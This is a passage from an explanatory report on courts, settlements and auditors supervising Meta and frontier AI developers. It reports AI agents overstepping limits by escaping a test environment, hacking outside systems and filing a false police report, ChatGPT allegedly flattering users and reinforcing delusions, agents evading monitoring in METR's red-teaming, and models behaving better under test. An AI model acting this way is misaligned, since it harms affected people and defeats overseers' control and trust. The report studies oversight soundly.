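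New Mexico refused to join the multistate settlement. It had taken its own case to trial, where a jury found 75,000 violations of state law and imposed $375 million in penalties. In August 2026 a court there ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to reduce the harm and limited under-18 accounts to 90 hours a month. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the settlement weaker than New Mexico's result, Fortune reported.

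The time limits are harder to compare. Ninety hours a month is about three hours a day, while the settlement's default is two, but a parent can raise that limit, and it excludes messaging and long videos. New Mexico also did not get an independent auditor. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reported that Meta whistleblowers and others considered the auditor a key part of the settlement, though none of them thought the provision perfect. A state with a strict order and no auditor will have to find violations itself, probably with much less access to Meta's data than an auditor would have.

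Other critics think the states got too much, or got it in the wrong way. Calvert, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, notes the argument that the states used a settlement to obtain some changes that would violate the First Amendment if a legislature required them. He also mentions the charge of "regulatory capture via litigation", a worry about Meta's competitors, who had no part in the case and now face pressure to accept rules that Meta helped write.

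Both arguments have some force, though Meta is rich, has good lawyers and could have continued the trial. The states' threat to sue TikTok, YouTube and Snap is also real, but these competitors can still defend themselves in court, and Meta's agreement sets no legal standard for them.

### Meta's AI chatbots

The judgment covers Facebook and Instagram. Its main duties concern feeds, time limits, age checks and parental controls, and none is specifically about AI chatbots. PPC Land's account mentions chatbots only in the definition of new competitors, which excludes products that are mainly chatbots. A company that offers only a chatbot therefore cannot affect whether the stricter industry-wide limits apply, however much time teenagers spend with it.

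People can talk to some of the chatbots in Meta's own apps through Instagram's messages, and teenagers can still use messaging after the daily limit and during the night block. Unless the agreement's definition of messaging excludes conversations with software, a teenager who could not watch short videos at 2 a.m. might still be able to use a chatbot. The age checks should help Meta identify which chatbot users are teenagers, but the main terms don't require the auditor to test what chatbots tell them.

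Jennifer King, a privacy and data policy fellow at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement puts AI developers "on notice" because they will not have five to seven years to work out how to treat children and teenagers. She may be right about the threat of lawsuits, but the auditing provisions would need considerable changes to suit a chatbot. An auditor can confirm from records that Meta hid like counts, but would have to hold many test conversations to learn how a chatbot responds to a distressed 14-year-old.

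The states' release of claims against Meta does not cover certain investigations of its products and practices, which Colorado's attorney general listed in a letter the day before the judgment. The parties did not attach the letter to the settlement, so the public cannot tell from the agreement whether chatbots are on the list.

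## Lawsuits and agreements that could place AI developers under supervision

As of early December 2026, no American court was publicly known to have put an AI developer under supervision for the safety of its models. Google's technical committee enforces competition rules, and Meta's auditor will check how Facebook and Instagram treat teenagers. But nonprofits, injured users and several states are asking judges to make developers change how they build and run their models.

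Supervision could also begin outside these lawsuits. The FTC put Facebook under an order through a settlement. In October 2026 it demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Prosecutors could charge a developer and then require a monitor, as they did with HSBC, or a judge could put the developer on probation, as one did with PG&E.

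Clearview AI, which sells software that identifies people from photographs, is already under a consent decree. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued the company in an Illinois state court. The decree bars Clearview from offering its facial recognition products to private customers anywhere in the country, according to Edelson, the law firm that represented the groups. The groups could rely on an Illinois statute about biometric data, while plaintiffs in the newer cases mostly have to use general laws not written with AI in mind.

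### A request to stop five developers

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026.

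Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not find out for days. The plaintiffs also describe agents that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also cite the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and the company told prospective investors that a catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

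California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice that breaks another law can count as unlawful under this one, which makes the statute very flexible. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches human abilities) or superintelligence;
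- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also call the conduct a public nuisance, which is an interference with something the whole community shares, such as public health. Their claims are not equally strong. Hacking is already a crime, although a court would have to decide whose intent matters when an AI agent acts without instructions. No statute forbids a company from developing general intelligence, so the claim against developing it depends much more on the nuisance theory.

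The plaintiffs want two injunctions, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day they sued. The other would stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable AI. The first would be hard to apply, because a new model might be better than the old one at biology and worse at writing software. A judge would probably need an expert to tell which models the order covered.

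Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. No defendant had filed a response by November 13.

### Whether a judge can hear the case

Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with threats from AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

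This may be enough in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can count staff time spent responding to a practice that threatened its mission, unless it spent that time only preparing to sue. Federal courts are stricter, so suing in state court helps the plaintiffs. The companies can still argue that a group founded to campaign on AI would have spent the money on AI anyway. The Irreplaceable Education Fund says it moved resources from other work, which is a better answer to that argument.

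Suing in California state court also avoids the limit that the Supreme Court placed on universal injunctions in *CASA*. That limit concerns the powers of federal courts, so it does not stop a state judge from issuing an order that protects the general public.

Judicial abstention is a bigger obstacle. California judges can decline to decide an unfair competition case if it would require them to make complex economic policy, or if an injunction would be too burdensome to monitor and a more effective remedy exists elsewhere. The companies could fairly argue that a freeze on AI development meets both conditions. They could also point out that California's legislature considered the dangers in 2025 and chose to require published safety plans and incident reports instead of a ban.

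OpenAI has already made a similar argument in federal court. When a Hawaii resident sued the company over the risks of AI, it replied that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's Scientific American article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The nonprofits' best reply is that no agency has the power to stop a dangerous model, so if a judge abstains, nobody will deal with the problem. That is a good reason for a court to act, but it does not make a court any better at deciding how capable AI should be.

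Commentators have been sceptical. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but thinks it much harder to show that the law allows a court to suspend a whole category of technology. He also objects that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it, when regulators can manage the risks of many medicines that people do not fully understand. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were also doubtful about suing before a disaster happens.

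### Speech, federal law and future harm

Developers will probably argue that an order against releasing a model restrains speech in advance, which the First Amendment almost never allows. Courts have treated some computer code as speech. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech and let a mother's lawsuit over her son's death proceed. Chapman and colleagues note that Character.AI and Google settled before trial, so no appeals court reviewed that ruling.

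Developers have also challenged much milder rules. Elon Musk's xAI argues that a California law violates the First Amendment by requiring a high-level summary of the data used to train a model. A trial judge refused to suspend the law and xAI appealed, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project. Colorado's AI law was on hold in June 2026 while a court considered another xAI challenge, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration*. An order about hacking would raise fewer problems, because it would restrict what an agent does to other people's computers and not what a model can say.

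Federal pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, is a weaker defence for now. It usually requires a conflict with an act of Congress or a federal regulation, and Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. President Trump's preference that companies police themselves does not displace California's nuisance law. A future statute could, and it could end a state court's supervision of an AI developer as suddenly as Congress replaced the Bell System decree in 1996.

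Social media companies used to defeat many suits by invoking Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Chapman and colleagues report that courts increasingly let such suits proceed. A chatbot writes its own answers, so its developer has more trouble claiming that somebody else posted them.

The plaintiffs must also prove that a future wrong is likely. Adolph Lyons could not get an order against chokeholds because he could not show that the police would probably choke him again. The nonprofits can cite a series of recent incidents as evidence that agents may hack again. Their evidence that AI could cause human extinction is mostly forecasts, and Amodei's 25% forecast is not evidence that any particular company's next model will cause a disaster. A judge would also have to weigh that risk against the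 harm of freezing five companies while others, including foreign ones, continued.

If the nonprofits win any order, it will probably be narrower than a freeze, such as one setting rules for containing agents during tests. A narrower order would also be much easier to supervise.

Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. Companies that want to slow down but fear antitrust law might privately welcome a judge's order.

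### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. His claims include deceptive practices, negligence, defective products, fraud and public nuisance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. Uthmeier asked the court to stop the alleged deceptive practices and nuisance and to hold Altman personally liable. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* adds that the state wants limits on how OpenAI collects children's data.

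In September Uthmeier filed a motion in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). The injunction would stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT, according to Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*. Uthmeier argued that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026).

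This request is the closest of those pending to a supervised order, because it would let development continue under outside oversight. The judge would have to decide who counts as independent, what the guardrails should be and when a model counts as new. A county judge could appoint an expert to help, but a small court would still be supervising a very complicated technology.

After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have influenced that decision. But no judge ordered the pause, so OpenAI could decide for itself when the safeguards were good enough. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

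Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and falsely compassionate so that people would trust it and keep using it. They also allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI said it had added parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

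*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all the states suing OpenAI except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. The eight states have less money and expertise to share than that larger group. Still, one state, New Mexico, won $942 million from Meta using similar consumer protection claims.

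The states also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. This is an unusual demand in a consumer protection case. The suits combine harm to children with fears about agents, as the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) shows. A court could supervise changes to ChatGPT for teenagers much like the changes at Meta, but it would need a very different kind of expert to judge whether a model was safe to improve itself.

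Eight courts could issue inconsistent orders about the same product, so a single negotiated settlement seems more likely. But the Meta case took 34 months from complaint to consent judgment. At that speed, OpenAI would come under supervision in August 2029, when the versions of ChatGPT in the complaints would be long out of use.

### People harmed by chatbots

Individuals and families have also filed dozens of suits against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) accuses the company of designing a defective product, failing to warn users and violating the Unfair Competition Law. Tech Justice Law (2025) also represents Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter whose complaint says he had a normal life until ChatGPT induced a mental health crisis in May 2025. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) adds a claim of negligent entrustment, which usually means giving something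 dangerous to a person likely to misuse it.

The usual remedy for most of these claims is damages. The unfair competition claim matters more for supervision because it lets a judge order a company to change its product. In some of the suits, plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called this claim unconventional and the wider theories untested. If a court accepted it, the remedy could be specific, such as a rule about what ChatGPT must do when a user describes suicidal thoughts.

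Lawsuits by individuals may never lead to court supervision. A grieving family can reasonably accept a private payment instead of years of litigation, and the settlement may leave no court order to enforce. States are more likely to insist on design changes because they also represent future users. Kentucky, for example, sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that the company promised children safety while its chatbots exposed them to sexual conversations and encouraged self-harm and violence (Kentucky Attorney General, 2026).

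### A framework for what to ask the court for

*Designing Technology Remedies*, a May 2026 review of nearly 100 earlier remedies, gives these plaintiffs detailed advice on what to ask for if they win. Chapman and colleagues looked at FTC orders, civil rights settlements and public health litigation as well as technology cases. They argue that damages alone did not change how tobacco and drug companies behaved, because a profitable company can absorb the cost.

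The paper sorts its recommendations into three groups. Preventive remedies change the product, for example by making default settings safer for minors. Mitigating remedies help users report harm and get a response within a set time. Governance remedies change who makes decisions and who checks them. The paper advises against relying on staff training alone, or on asking users to consent to having their data used or shared. Both are common in settlements and easy for a company to document.

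The framework's governance measures include an independent outside monitor with the authority to audit. The case for a monitor is stronger for chatbots than for most products because a company can change a chatbot every few weeks. A court that hears from the parties only when they disagree would usually be looking at an old version. A standing monitor could learn how the system works once and then follow the changes. To support the monitor, the framework includes a senior compliance officer inside the company, independent surveys of users, and protection for outside researchers. Surveys are suited to small harms that affect many people, but they would not detect a very rare disaster.

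Four of the eight authors work for Tech Justice Law. Two of them, Meetali Jain and Sarah Kay Wiley, also represent the plaintiff in *Lines*, which they filed in June, a month after publishing the framework. The authors consulted state attorneys general, plaintiffs' lawyers, researchers and technologists, but list no lawyers who defend companies. The framework is therefore best read as a well-researched list of what plaintiffs should request. The companies would want to know what each remedy costs and how often it has worked, though earlier monitorships provide little evidence about the latter.

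### One duty written two ways

Suppose a judge wants to prevent another incident like the one in July. The order could state the duty broadly:

> The Developer shall take all reasonable steps to prevent its AI agents from gaining unauthorised access to outside computers.

Or it could state it measurably:

> The Developer shall not use or release a new model as an agent until the monitor has run it 300 times in the Developer's test environment and it has reached no outside computer. If an agent later reaches an outside computer without permission, the Developer shall send the monitor the full log within 48 hours of the connection.

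Suppose an agent escapes on a Monday, and the company notices on Friday but tells nobody for another week. Under the broad version, the company would describe its firewalls and security staff, and the two sides' experts would disagree about what was reasonable. The judge would probably find a fair ground of doubt and refuse to hold the company in contempt. Under the measurable version, the judge could see that the company was late by comparing when the agent connected, as recorded in the log, with when the monitor received the log.

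The 48 hours start with the connection rather than its discovery because otherwise a company that watched its agents less carefully would get more time. This is a little harsh, since inability to comply is a defense to civil contempt. Requiring the company to review its logs every day would mostly solve that problem.

The measurable version is easier to enforce, but 300 clean runs would not rule out rare escapes. A model that escapes once in every 100 runs would have a 5% chance of passing. One that escapes once in every 1,000 runs would pass about 74% of the time, and would then escape about 100 times in 100,000 runs of ordinary work. To have a 95% chance of catching that model, the monitor would need about 3,000 runs. A model might also behave better in a test than elsewhere.

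Tests also go out of date. A later model may have been trained on the tasks, or may have new tools that give it ways out that the tests don't cover. The broad duty has less of this problem, because what counts as reasonable can change with the industry. The judge could keep the measurable duty current by having the monitor replace the tasks every three months.

Rule 65(d) makes this slightly awkward in federal court, because an injunction cannot just refer to another document for the acts it requires. A judge therefore could not safely order a developer to follow whatever instructions the monitor wrote next. The measurable version mostly avoids this problem because new tasks change only the monitor's work, and the developer must still wait until the model passes. If the developer thinks a test is unfair, a special master could decide the dispute within days while the model stays out of use.

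The word "new" is the weakest part of the measurable version, because a developer could retrain a model and call it an update. The order could instead cover any change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but developers change these often, and doing 300 runs each time could become expensive. A better rule might require a short test after every change and the full test when the short one shows that the model has become more capable.

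### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI has accepted some duties without court involvement. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. It needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because both oversee charities. That September, Public Citizen had asked them to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the company. The attorneys general allowed the reorganisation in return for commitments, which Delaware set out in a statement of no objection and California in a memorandum of understanding.

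Under these commitments, the foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can require changes to a model or stop its release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to how it is governed.

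The committee can stop a release, which is more power than any court has given Google's or Microsoft's technical committee. But its members sit on OpenAI's nonprofit board, so it is not an outside supervisor. Its chair does not sit on the for-profit company's board, which should make the committee more independent of the company.

The two attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's promises, but users and campaign groups generally cannot. If OpenAI broke a promise, an attorney general would have to sue, prove the breach and persuade a judge to order the company to comply. A further breach could be contempt only after that order. A consent decree would avoid most of these steps. The attorneys general could also agree with OpenAI to change the terms without asking a judge, and their successors may care less about the terms.

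They could turn the promises into a consent judgment if they had a legal claim against OpenAI to settle. Bringing a suit and settling it the same day would look artificial, but Facebook and the Justice Department did something similar over housing advertisements.

### Auditors without a court

Developers have recently given outsiders much more access than a court has required. Anthropic (October 2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

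In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements started quickly, put technically skilled people inside the companies, and have already produced some results. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, METR (October 2026) reported that two researchers had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors these runs for its most capable models. A court probably could not have obtained the same change within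 a year.

The drawback is that the companies can end these arrangements. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its examiners, a developer could decline to renew an agreement after a bad report. METR also works inside both companies, much as Robert Warshaw monitored both Oakland and Maricopa County, and few other groups could replace it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which major developers signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. EconoTimes pointed out in November that it had no mandatory timeline and no penalty. The government added dates in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. The companies will therefore have to choose their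 auditors before the minimum standards are settled. Facebook's experience with PwC suggests that an auditor needs to know from the start whether to test the company's own list of controls or look for what the list omits.

Illinois has gone further by legally requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A developer cannot end the audits because it dislikes a report, and nobody has to prove a past violation before they begin. The developer could still challenge the law in court, and Congress could override it.

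Better access may not be enough to answer the most important questions. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals the company did not intend (misalignment). METR examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

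METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. METR's access helped it check a specific safeguard, but could not show what the models would do in untested situations. A court-appointed monitor could compel more documents but would face the same problem, because that evidence does not yet exist.

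OpenAI could not meet the eight states' demand about self-improving models if its evidence of alignment is no better than Anthropic's, and the order would then work as a ban. A judge might still decide that a ban is justified, but should do so openly and not leave a monitor to discover that the order has that effect. METR's reason for thinking the risk low will also weaken as models improve, so a supervisor would have to repeat the assessment before each major release instead of once a year.
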